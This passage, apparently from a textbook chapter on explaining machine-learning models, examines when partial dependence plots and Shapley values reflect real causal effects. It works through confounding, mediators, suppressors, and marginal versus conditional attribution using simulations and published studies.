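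*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether attribution scores can identify the internal features that matter. The experiment used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. A *sparse autoencoder*, which is a second network, rewrote the activity in one of the model's layers as 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given text. Two small classifiers, called *probes*, then learned to judge from these features whether a one-sentence film review was positive. One probe, a linear formula, was right about 76% of the time, and the other, a small neural network, was right about 74% of the time.

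Xie and Al-Moubayed then measured each of 116 internal features in two ways. They calculated the feature's Shapley value for the probe's judgement, averaged over many reviews. They also nudged the feature inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed how likely the model was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

The comparison used rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

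| Comparison | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and size of measured effect | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values and direction of measured effect | −0.05 | −0.16 |

The correlations for size were statistically significant but weak, and those for direction were indistinguishable from zero. For the neural-network probe, Shapley values and two other attribution methods correlated with each other much more strongly, at 0.42 to 0.80. An analyst who took that agreement as confirmation would have been too confident.

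A second test used edits with a known effect. When the researchers added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, Shapley values ranked an internal feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the ranking was correct 52% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the model usually responded to the edit. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

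This experiment is weaker evidence against Shapley values than the correlations suggest. The scores measure how much an internal feature matters to the probe, whereas the nudges test its effect on GPT-2. A feature could matter a great deal to the probe and hardly at all to GPT-2's next word, and then both measurements would be correct. The experiment does undermine using a feature's score to infer its effect on GPT-2. However, it covers only one small model, one layer and one task, and none of the correlations remained significant after statistical correction when the researchers repeated the test with random sets of 20 features.

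### Training data and whole images

Some answers to "why" lie outside the trained model altogether. The teacher can discover that ten extra points add 1.6 hours to the estimate, but varying the grade won't reveal why they add 1.6 and not some other amount. The slope of the backwards regression comes from the records:

slope = 4 × 3² / (4² × 3² + 9²) = 36/225 = 0.16

Here 4 is the number of points an extra hour brings, 3 is the standard deviation of study time, and 9 is the standard deviation of the noise in grades. If the noise had half that standard deviation, the last term would be 4.5² and the slope 0.22, so the same ten points would add 2.2 hours to the prediction. Finding this out requires intervening on the exam or the training data and then refitting the model. Perturbing the inputs can't reveal it, because the fitted model stays the same.

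In other cases, the explanation lies in several inputs together rather than in any one of them. Changing the background or lighting of a photograph can alter a classifier's label even when changing one background pixel does not. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, conclude that pixels are often the wrong units for explaining image classifiers. They look for explanations based on properties that people recognise, such as the shape of a bird's wing or fluid around a lung.

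This choice brings confounding back. An analyst who varies pixels knows she has all of them, but a list of recognisable properties may leave out one that matters, such as the lighting. If the missing property affects both the output and a listed property, it is a hidden confounder. Sani and colleagues therefore use a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. It searches a set of labelled images and the classifier's outputs for independences, assuming that outputs don't affect images.

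The researchers tested the method on artificial pictures of bars, circles and triangles, with a classifier built to use only horizontal and vertical bars. Triangles appeared more often alongside horizontal bars, so they were associated with the output. The researchers then left horizontal bars off the list of properties. The algorithm still identified vertical bars as a possible cause and attributed the triangles' association to something missing from the list.

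They also ran experiments on real images. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, the most stable possible causes of its output were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays with 75% accuracy, they were three lung findings, including fluid around the lung. Two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, highlighted the bird's body in the first task and large parts of the lungs in the second. Highlighting can't distinguish wing shape from wing pattern, because both occupy the same pixels.

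The bird and X-ray results are plausible, but nobody knows the right answers for those networks, so the artificial pictures are better evidence. The method also gives up the main advantage of perturbation, which is direct experiment. It instead infers causes from observations and relies on faithfulness, the assumption that effects don't happen to cancel out. If someone could produce a photograph of the same bird with only its wing pattern changed, running it through the network would again be a direct experiment, and it would test a property that is meaningful to a bird-watcher.

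### Is knowing the difference already an explanation?

Sani and colleagues take their idea of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward, whose account also supports a defense of input perturbation. According to Woodward, an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have been different. X helps explain Y if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on X would change Y. Older theories, which treated explanation as deduction from laws or as statistical relevance, had trouble with the example of a flagpole and its shadow. Given the sun's angle, we can calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length or the other way round, but only the height explains the length. On Woodward's account, this is because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, while lengthening the shadow by some other means wouldn't make the pole taller.

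By this standard, changing an input can itself explain an output, as well as provide evidence for a later explanation. If someone asks why the model estimated 12.4 hours instead of 10.8, "because the grade was 85 instead of 75" is a true causal answer. It would be unreasonable to reject it for leaving out the arithmetic, just as we don't reject the explanation of the shadow for leaving out the physics of light.

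The reply is right about how an output depends on the inputs, so the claim that varying inputs does not by itself explain outputs must be narrowed. Such explanations also vary in how much they explain. The four-cell table for the rejected applicant explains more than two separate changes to her file because it includes the case where both inputs change.

But Woodward's standard also applies to the other questions, and changing a model's inputs does not meet it there. Someone can know every output of the lender's program without knowing whether it would have checked the balance of an applicant whose score was too low, or know the whole line relating grades to estimated hours without knowing how a less random exam would have changed that line. Intervening on the student's grade would not change how long she had studied, so her grade explains the model's estimate of her hours but not the hours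 themselves.

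## When changing an input measures an effect in the world

The teacher's model estimates hours of study from grades. If she instead fits a model that predicts grades from hours, changing its input from 10 hours to 11 raises the predicted grade by 4 points, and studying for an extra hour would raise the actual grade by the same amount. Changing a model's input can therefore measure an effect in the world.

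### The adjustment formula inside a common plot

A *partial dependence plot*, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, shows how a model's average output changes with one input. The analyst picks a value x for that input and enters it in every record, leaving the other inputs as they were. She runs the model on the altered records, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values of x to draw a curve. If f is the model, X the input she varies and Z all the other inputs, the height of the curve at x is

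PD(x) = Σ P(z) · f(x, z)

where P(z) is the share of records in which the other inputs have the values z.

Zhao and Hastie point out that this is the back-door adjustment formula. A model trained to predict Y usually estimates the average of Y among cases with the same inputs, written E[Y|x, z]. If its estimates are right, then

PD(x) = Σ P(z) · E[Y|x, z]

and the right-hand side equals E[Y|do(X=x)] whenever Z meets the back-door criterion. Friedman's reason for averaging this way had nothing to do with causes. If a model adds a function of X to a function of the other inputs, the plot recovers the function of X, apart from a constant.

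Take a model of the job-training records that has enrolment and motivation as inputs. Its plot averages the chances of finding work for motivated people and for everyone else, who each make up half the population:

PD(enrolled) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

PD(not enrolled) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

The difference is the programme's true effect of 10 percentage points. If the agency had never recorded motivation, the model would predict from enrolment alone, and the same procedure would give 64% and 36%.

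The plot shows the effect of X on Y under four conditions:

1. The model's output is close to the true average of Y for every combination of inputs that the plot uses.
2. The other inputs block every back-door path from X to Y.
3. None of the other inputs is an effect of X.
4. The data contain cases at or near every combination that the plot uses.

An analyst can check the model's accuracy on new cases and look for gaps in the data. But she can't find out whether a back-door path is open, or whether another input is an effect of X, by changing more inputs, because both depend on the causal graph.

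Gaps in the data matter because a model makes predictions even for combinations of inputs that never occur, and no record can show that those predictions are wrong. In *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, Zhao (2024) gives the example of a television weatherman who always reads out a weather model's forecast. A plot can't separate his contribution to the forecast from the weather model's, because what he says always matches what the model computed. Zhao also lists the assumption of *consistency*, which means that the result is the same whether X is set to x or takes that value in the ordinary way. The intervention on body mass index was too vague to satisfy this assumption.

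### Three attempts with real data

Zhao and Hastie apply the causal reading to house prices in 506 areas in and around Boston. They use three kinds of model and vary the input for the level of nitrogen oxides in the air. The other inputs include crime, the number of rooms and the distance to the city's employment centres. They assume that pollution affects none of the other inputs and that these inputs block every back-door path. Under these assumptions, the plots suggest that pollution has little effect on prices until it reaches a fairly high level, where prices drop.

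If the assumptions are right, buyers tolerate dirty air up to a threshold. But one of the inputs is the share of poorer residents, and dirty air could change who moves in. The plot would then leave out part of pollution's effect. Zhao and Hastie say the drop might come from confounding that the inputs don't capture.

In a study of 39,797 online news articles, the order of events makes the assumptions easier to defend. Editors usually settle the title near the end, so it is unlikely to affect an article's other recorded properties. In the raw data, articles with strongly positive or negative titles get up to 30% more shares on social networks. In the partial dependence plot, the effect is at most 10%, which is the better estimate if the records include everything that leads editors to choose such titles.

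A third dataset covers the fuel economy of 398 car models. Plots from three kinds of predictive model all show acceleration having little effect, but the direction of the effect differs between them. At least one of the predictive models must therefore fit too poorly for us to read its plot as an effect.

### A subscription business with known effects

A simulation makes it possible to compare a model's apparent effects with the true ones. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. Each customer's chance of renewing depends on a score:

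score = 0.18 · need + 0.10 · economy + 0.08 · usage + 0.05 · discount + 0 · advertising + other terms

The simulation multiplies the score by 7 and converts the result to a probability with an S-shaped curve. "Need" is how much the customer feels she needs the product, and the company has no record of it. The company also knows only how many bugs she reported, not how many she encountered.

Dillon and colleagues trained a model on eight recorded features with XGBoost, a method that adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. They plotted each feature's Shapley values, which divide every prediction among the inputs, instead of its partial dependence. Confounding and poor fit can make either kind of plot misleading.

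| Feature | Apparent effect on renewal | True effect | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional economy | Positive | Positive | Nothing |
| Advertising | Positive | None | Poor fit, with few cases to correct it |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Open back-door path through need |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Open back-door path through need |

The model correctly estimates the economy's effect on renewal because the economy varies independently of everything else about the customer. Going from the worst regional economy to the best raises a 50% chance of renewal to about 67%.

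Discounts appear to reduce renewals because the sales staff give the largest ones to customers who seem least interested. Customers with a need score of −1 get an average discount of 31%, and those with a score of +1 get 19%. The true effect of a discount is small and positive. The largest discount in the simulation, 50%, raises a 50% chance of renewal to about 54%, while one extra point of need raises it to 78%. Need isn't one of the model's inputs, so a larger discount lowers the model's predicted chance of renewal.

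Bug reports are misleading in the opposite direction. Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they are also more likely to report them. The model therefore predicts that customers who report many bugs are more likely to renew, even though reporting a bug doesn't affect renewal and encountering one makes it slightly less likely. The prediction is good, and the finance department can use it to forecast revenue, but adding bugs would cause some customers to leave.

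The error about advertising has a different source. The company advertises most to heavy users and to customers whose product has just had an upgrade. The records include both usage and upgrades, so the other inputs block every back-door path. But advertising combines information about these two causes of renewal in one number, and XGBoost is designed to favour simple models, so it relies partly on advertising instead of on usage and upgrades. The records contain little evidence that could correct this, because customers with the same usage and upgrade date differ in advertising by at most about 10%.

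Dillon and colleagues corrected the error with *double machine learning*, which has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Test whether the part of advertising that the first model failed to predict is related to the part of renewal that the second failed to predict.

If advertising works, customers who saw more of it than their usage and upgrades would suggest should renew more often than expected. The test gave a p-value of 0.85, meaning that if advertising had no effect, chance would produce a relationship at least this strong 85% of the time. The method therefore correctly found no evidence of an effect.

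For discounts, the same method gave a large negative estimate. It can adjust only for recorded confounders, and need wasn't recorded. To estimate the effect correctly, the company would have to measure need, give out some discounts at random, or find something that changes discounts but is unrelated to need.

Dillon and colleagues note that nothing seems wrong with the conclusion that advertising works. A manager will look for a mistake in a report that bugs please customers, but may simply increase the advertising budget after reading that advertising works.

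### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Caruana (2017) writes in *Transparent ML* that low-risk patients could go home with antibiotics, while high-risk patients would be admitted to hospital. One method learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

The pattern in the records was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia very high-risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose workings they could inspect.

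Some invented figures show why sending asthmatics home would be a mistake. Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die under ordinary care. Under the same care, 20% of asthmatics would die, but the hospital sends them all to intensive care, where 6% die. A model trained on these records predicts a 6% risk of death for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else. If the hospital then treats asthmatics as low-risk, at least 20% of them may die.

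Unlike the discount case, this one needs no hidden common cause to produce the pattern. Under the hospital's rules, having asthma really improves a patient's chances, by getting her into intensive care. But doctors are deciding where to treat her, not whether she has asthma, so they need P(death|asthma, do(ordinary care)). Adding the type of care to the model's inputs wouldn't provide that probability, because these records contain no asthmatics in ordinary care. Acting on the prediction would also remove the arrow from asthma to intensive care that made the prediction accurate.

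A model that suits one purpose can be dangerous for another. Caruana (2022) considers a later pneumonia model suitable for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The model also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. An insurer that expects hospitals to keep treating such patients as they do now can use these patterns without knowing their causes.

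### When another input is a mediator

Even with perfect predictions and no confounding, a plot can leave out much of a feature's effect. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, use the example of parents' income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salaries S. Apart from noise, and in arbitrary units,

F = 2P³

S = F − P²

Higher parental income increases school funding, which raises salaries, but with funding held fixed, higher parental income lowers salaries. Suppose a model has learned the equation for salary, S, exactly. If we change only the model's income input from 0.5 to 1, funding stays at 0.25 and the predicted salary falls from 0 to −0.75. If a family's income actually rises from 0.5 to 1, funding rises to 2 and the salary rises to 1.

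The partial dependence plot slopes downward because it holds funding fixed, even though higher income raises salaries over this range. It correctly shows the *direct effect* of income, the part that doesn't pass through the other inputs. Someone deciding whether to give parents money needs to know the *total effect*. Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence plots always show this kind of direct effect on the model's output when the records used to draw the plots come from the causal model of the inputs.

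Their remedy is a *causal dependence plot*. The analyst supplies a causal model of the inputs, and the method follows the three steps for counterfactuals: it infers each family's noise terms, sets income to the new value, and recomputes funding before running the predictive model. To show the total effect, the method lets every input that depends on income change with it. Other versions show only the direct effect or only the part that passes through funding.

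The causal model doesn't need to include the outcome, because the predictive model supplies that part. This makes the plot a good way to see how the output would change if the person's feature changed, as when the patient loses weight and their blood pressure then falls. But the plot describes real salaries only if the predictive model is right about them. In the same example, a random forest showed the direct effect of income as positive when it is negative. If the analyst is unsure whether income affects funding, she can draw the plot under both assumptions and see how much it changes.

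Direct and total effects can also have opposite signs in real data. In the Boston records, houses farther from the employment centres tend to cost more. But when Zhao and Hastie varied the distance and held crime and the other inputs fixed, their model predicted that prices would fall with distance, mainly in the areas nearest the centres. Both results could be correct, because buyers may like a short journey to work but dislike other things about central locations, such as crime.

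The subscription company has the same problem with sales calls. Each call adds about 0.038 to a customer's renewal score: 0.005 directly, 0.015 because a call is also an interaction, and about 0.018 because it makes the customer feel that she needs the product. The model has interactions as a separate input, so holding them fixed leaves out at least two-fifths of the effect. Dillon and colleagues trained another model with sales calls as its only input, and the apparent effect of a call was much closer to the true one. Leaving out the other inputs worked because the simulation assigns sales calls at random, and it would not have worked for discounts.

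### When an irrelevant input improves the prediction

Mediators can make a plot understate an effect. A different structure makes a feature look important even though it neither affects the outcome nor has any association with it. Suppose one microphone picks up a voice Y together with the hum N of an air conditioner, while another picks up only the hum:

X₁ = Y + N

X₂ = N

X₁ − X₂ predicts the voice exactly. Raising X₂ by 1 while holding X₁ fixed lowers the output by 1, so the partial dependence plot for X₂ is a steep downward line. But the hum is unrelated to the voice, and turning off the air conditioner wouldn't change what the speaker says.

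Statisticians call X₂ a *suppressor* because the model uses it to remove noise from another input. The plot is misleading because X₁, the first microphone's reading, is a collider, meaning that both the hum and the voice affect it. Holding X₁ fixed creates an association between the two. If the reading stays the same and there is more hum, there must be less voice.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example with the same structure. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, although his doctor told him not to. His blood glucose G depends on the carbohydrate C that he ate and on whether he has diabetes (Y=1) or not (Y=0):

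G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. From these figures, the probability of diabetes works out as

P(Y=1|G, C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4 · (G − 0.4 · C − 109.3)))

If a man's glucose is 135 and he reports eating 60 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, the model gives him a 66% chance of having diabetes. If we change only the breakfast input to 90 grams, the prediction falls to about 2%. The lower figure is correct if he misreported his breakfast and actually ate 90 grams, because a larger meal would explain the high reading. But eating more doesn't protect anyone from diabetes. If he had eaten 30 grams more, his glucose would have been 12 points higher and the prediction would have stayed at 66%.

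This example shows a limit of Dillon and colleagues' rule of thumb that adjusting for a variable is generally safer when an analyst is unsure whether to do so. They suggest this because adjusting needlessly tends to hide effects, while failing to adjust tends to create false ones. The rule may be reasonable when every candidate variable comes before the outcome. But glucose is an effect of diabetes, and adjusting for it creates a false effect of breakfast.

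Ordinary Shapley values also give breakfast a negative importance, because they partly reflect what it adds to the prediction once glucose is known. Martin and Haufe propose *cc-Shapley* values ("cc" stands for "causal context"), which treat the other features as if someone had set them. The importance of feature X in the context of other features S is then

E[Y|X, do(S)] − E[Y|do(S)]

Setting glucose from outside removes the arrows into it from breakfast and diabetes. What the patient ate then gives no information about whether he has diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. Glucose remains important, and it gets the credit for the improvement in accuracy that comes from knowing his breakfast.

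In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, because the model also has two measures of blood sugar. The cc-Shapley values show the expected positive association. Calculating them requires the causal graph, but Martin and Haufe used a discovery algorithm to find it in a test on 3,000 random linear systems with suitable noise.

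A high cc-Shapley value still doesn't mean that changing the feature would change the outcome. Glucose, for example, has a high value because it is a good sign of diabetes, but an injection that lowered a patient's glucose for an hour would not cure the diabetes.

### Finding direct causes without the whole graph

Drawing a complete causal graph is often impractical. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* examines what an analyst can learn from a model with less causal knowledge when the features are yes-or-no. It averages the model intervention effect, the change in the model's output when one feature goes from 0 to 1, over all the records. This average is the difference between two points on a partial dependence plot. According to the paper's main theorem, it is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome.

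The theorem assumes that the records include every relevant variable, that the outcome affects none of the model's inputs, that the model matches the true probabilities exactly, and that the data are faithful to the causal graph. Under these assumptions, once the direct causes of the outcome are known, no other input helps to predict it. For example, ice-cream sales predict drownings, but they would not affect the predictions of a perfect model whose inputs also included the number of people swimming and every other direct cause of drownings.

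The analyst doesn't need to know how the inputs affect one another, only that the outcome affects none of them. With 20 inputs, she can leave the causal order of all 190 pairs unsettled. The assumption about the outcome does not hold in the diabetes example, because the disease affects glucose.

Under the theorem's assumptions, a non-zero average change shows that the feature is a direct cause. The converse half of the theorem does not hold as stated, because a direct cause that helps some people and harms others can have an average change of zero. Suppose the job-training programme raises motivated people's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 10. If the two groups are the same size, the average change is zero, although enrolment directly affects everyone's chances. Motivated people still enrol more often, so enrolment and work remain associated, and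 the data can be faithful to the graph. The proof shows that the outcome depends on the feature once the other features are known, but it doesn't follow that the average change is non-zero. Looking at individual changes as well as their average would reveal the effect.

An indirect cause also scores zero if its whole effect passes through other inputs. If a model predicts insurance claims from both accidents and damage to the car, for example, a company could wrongly conclude that preventing accidents would not reduce claims.

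In experiments with simulated data and no hidden variables, the features with non-zero averages matched the true direct causes almost perfectly. With six hidden direct causes unrelated to the recorded features, the match fell to about 70%. The models' accuracy also fell, to between 63% and 68%, so poor accuracy can indicate that important causes are missing.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a model's apparent effects are right. In a simulated insurance dataset, the direct causes of a car's claim cost were the damage to the car, its value and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost with 98.6% accuracy. The regression's six largest average effects were all for damage and theft, but the random forest ranked a severe accident fourth, even though accidents affect this cost only through the other variables.

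### Predictive and causal importance side by side

A feature's usefulness for prediction and its effect on the outcome are separate quantities, and some recent studies measure both. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) present a neural network of the same name that estimates the effect of every feature in a table of observations. They define a feature's effect as the change in the average outcome, in standard deviations of the outcome, when someone moves the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. They trained the network on simulated tables, for which they could calculate the right answers.

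They compared FADO's estimates with Shapley values on five small causal structures, averaging over 50 simulated examples of each:

| Structure | Feature | True effect | Shapley value | FADO's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| X ← Z → Y | X | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| X → M → Y | X | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| X → M → Y | M | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Y → X | X | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
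| X → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The Shapley value of X is 0.52 whether X causes Y or Y causes X, since X is equally useful for predicting Y in both cases. When the effect of X passes through M, its Shapley value is close to zero, because X adds little to the prediction once the model has M as an input. The confounded feature's Shapley value is also close to zero, but only because the model has the confounder Z as an input.

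Across eight kinds of simulated data, Shapley values had correlations of 0.34 to 0.64 with the true effects. In every case, the features' plain correlations with the outcome matched the true effects at least as closely as Shapley values did. FADO's estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects.

FADO combines observations with assumptions to get causal information. It learns these assumptions from its training examples, and they describe what causal systems are usually like, such as which shapes of noise are common. If several causal models fit a table, its training pushes it towards an average of their effects, weighted by how plausible each model is under those assumptions. It therefore does worse when the noise follows a bell curve, which can hide the direction of causation, or when there are hidden confounders.

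FADO also made a serious mistake with real data. Flaxman and colleagues used data from a marketing experiment that sent e-mails to randomly chosen customers, and added a noisy copy of the outcome, which was whether a customer visited the website. Changing this added column could not affect whether anyone visited, but FADO estimated its effect at 1.03. It estimated the e-mail's effect at −0.01, which understated the experiment's result. In the small simulations, FADO had correctly estimated zero effect for a variable caused by the outcome, so good results there do not guarantee good results elsewhere.

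Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, instead compare which features predict the outcome with which predict how much a chosen treatment changes it. One of their datasets comes from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependant ranked 13th for predicting how long someone would be unemployed, but second for predicting the effect of the bonus.

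The second ranking is more useful to an official deciding whom to offer a bonus. A feature that strongly predicts long unemployment may be little help in predicting whether a bonus would shorten it, just as a cancer patient's chance of survival is little help in predicting whether radiotherapy would work. But the ranking doesn't show that the features themselves cause anything. Having another dependant, for example, would not help an unemployed person find work sooner.

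The estimates behind this ranking are also unstable. For a typical person in the Pennsylvania data, the main analysis found that the bonus shortened unemployment by about 7%. Five reruns with different random splits of the data averaged about 14%, but varied widely. Some of the change in rank could therefore be noise, even though the two rankings answer different questions.

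## Which values the other inputs should take when they are correlated

Shapley values were a poor guide to true effects in the tests of FADO, but people mostly use them to explain a model's predictions. They divide a prediction among the inputs by comparing what the model returns when more or fewer of the inputs are known. A model can't run with blanks, so somebody has to choose values for the unknown inputs. When inputs are correlated, the Shapley values can depend heavily on that choice.

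### How Shapley values divide a prediction

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. If they join the project one at a time, each person gets credit for how much the payoff rises when she joins. Her Shapley value is her average credit over all possible orders of joining.

To explain a prediction, analysts treat the inputs as the people and the model's output as the payoff. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The Shapley value of input i is then

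φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½ · [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Shapley proved that only this rule does this while also giving equal scores to inputs that contribute equally, giving zero to an input that never changes v, and adding each input's scores when two payoffs are added.

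The number of sets doubles with each new input, so a model with 20 inputs needs about a million values of v. Software usually estimates the scores from a sample instead. The best-known package is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

Shapley's proof takes v as given, so it doesn't settle how to fill in the unknown inputs. The *marginal* version draws them from their overall distribution, whatever the known inputs are. The *conditional* version draws them from the cases that share the known values:

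Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here x_S stands for the known values and X_rest for the inputs outside S. Many writers call the marginal version "interventional" because it sets the known inputs without changing the distribution of the others.

### Credit for an input the model ignores

Suppose a bike-hire company records whether each day is warm (x₁ = 1) and whether it falls in the summer half of the year (x₂ = 1). Each is true on half of all days, and the two agree on 90% of days. The company's model predicts a busy day whenever it is warm, and ignores the season:

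f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

For a warm summer day, the two versions fill in the blanks as follows.

| Known inputs | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 |
| Season | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal scores are

φ₁ = ½ · (1 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ₂ = ½ · (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional scores are

φ₁ = ½ · (1 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 0.9) = 0.3

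φ₂ = ½ · (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.2

The conditional version gives the season two-fifths of the credit, even though changing the season input would never change the output. Shapley's guarantee of a zero score doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to inputs that never change v. Learning that it is summer changes v by making a warm day more likely.

Janzing and colleagues use a similar example, with inputs that always agree, to argue for the marginal version. They reason that setting the model's season input to "summer" doesn't change the actual air temperature, so the temperature input should keep its overall distribution. Lundberg and Lee had defined their scores conditionally and used marginal draws as an approximation, because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Janzing and colleagues think the definition was wrong and should have used marginal draws, and they warn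 against trying to improve the software by making it follow the definition more closely.

Giving credit to an input the model ignores can also be useful. In redlining, lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods and so discriminated by race without asking applicants their race. If a model uses the neighbourhood and ignores race, the marginal version gives race a score of zero, while the conditional version gives it some credit. That credit could alert an auditor that the neighbourhood is a proxy for race, but it reflects only an association and doesn't show that anyone chose the neighbourhoods because of race.

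### Combinations that never occur

Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland prefer the conditional version. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), Aas and colleagues object to marginal draws because these give the model cases unlike any in the data, which can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated inputs.

An extreme example shows how. Suppose the bike company has two temperature sensors that always agree, so that x₁ and x₂ are both 1 on warm days and both 0 on cold ones. Compare two models:

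Model A: x₁

Model B: x₁ + 5 · (x₁ − x₂)

The term in brackets is zero on every day that ever occurs, so the models make identical predictions. On a warm day, Model A's marginal scores are 0.5 and 0. For Model B, v is 0.5 with neither input known, 3.5 with the first known, −2 with the second known and 1 with both. The scores are therefore

φ₁ = ½ · (3.5 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − (−2)) = 3

φ₂ = ½ · (−2 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 3.5) = −2.5

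All of this difference comes from combinations that never occur. If a model is right on every real day but returns a when only the first sensor reads warm and b when only the second does, its marginal scores on a warm day are

φ₁ = ¼ + (a − b)/4

φ₂ = ¼ − (a − b)/4

The training data do not limit a or b. The conditional version never uses such combinations and gives each sensor 0.25 in both models.

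Model B's odd scores are useful as a warning. If the second sensor breaks and reads cold on a warm day, Model A still returns 1 but Model B returns 6. An engineer would want to know this, and the conditional scores would not show it. But a score of −2.5 for a working sensor does not help a manager who asks why the model predicted a busy day yesterday.

Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch, later joined by Siyu Zhou, raised the same problem for *permutation importance*. To calculate it, an analyst shuffles one input's values among the records and measures how much worse the predictions become. Suppose the busy days are exactly the warm ones. Shuffling the second sensor's readings then makes about half the records impossible. Model A's predictions stay perfect, while Model B is wrong by 5 on each impossible record. The second sensor gets an importance of zero in Model A and a high importance in Model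 B, although the models agree on every real day. Shuffling correlated inputs forces a model to *extrapolate*, or make predictions for cases unlike any it learned from, and the importance score depends on how the model happens to extrapolate.

A dishonest developer could exploit this. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Slack and others on models that discriminate illegally among real applicants but behave differently on the artificial cases that SHAP creates, so their scores make them look fair.

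### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues reject both marginal and conditional scores as general measures of importance. Marginal scores depend on artificial cases, while conditional scores require a model of how all the inputs relate, and the model being examined may not include one.

Conditional scores also depend on what counts as a separate input. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a steady job and live north of the river. Each is true of half the applicants, independently of the other. For an approved applicant, the job and the address get 0.375 each. Now suppose the file also includes a postcode that says only whether the applicant lives north of the river. The predictions stay the same, but the conditional scores become

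Job: ⅓ · 0.25 + ⅔ · 0.5 = 0.417

Address and postcode: ⅓ · 0.25 + ⅙ · 0.5 = 0.167 each

The address's score falls by more than half, and even the job's score changes. If the address were legally sensitive and the postcode were not, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same decisions, depending on whether they counted the postcode.

Some of their objections apply even when the inputs are independent and the two versions agree. If a model multiplies inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the product. Suppose three such inputs are 10, 1 and 0.1, so that the output is 1 and each score is ⅓. Adding 0.1 to the third input would double the output, while adding 0.1 to the first would raise it by 1%. The equal scores therefore don't indicate how the model would respond to a change, though they may divide the joint result fairly.

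Users may not notice such limits. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use.

### Drawing the inputs from a causal graph

A third way to fill in the blanks is to let the unknown inputs respond as the features would if someone intervened in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define

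v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues start from the same formula, but they use "do" to mean setting the value of a model input. Heskes and colleagues use it to mean changing the feature itself, which also changes any other inputs that the feature affects.

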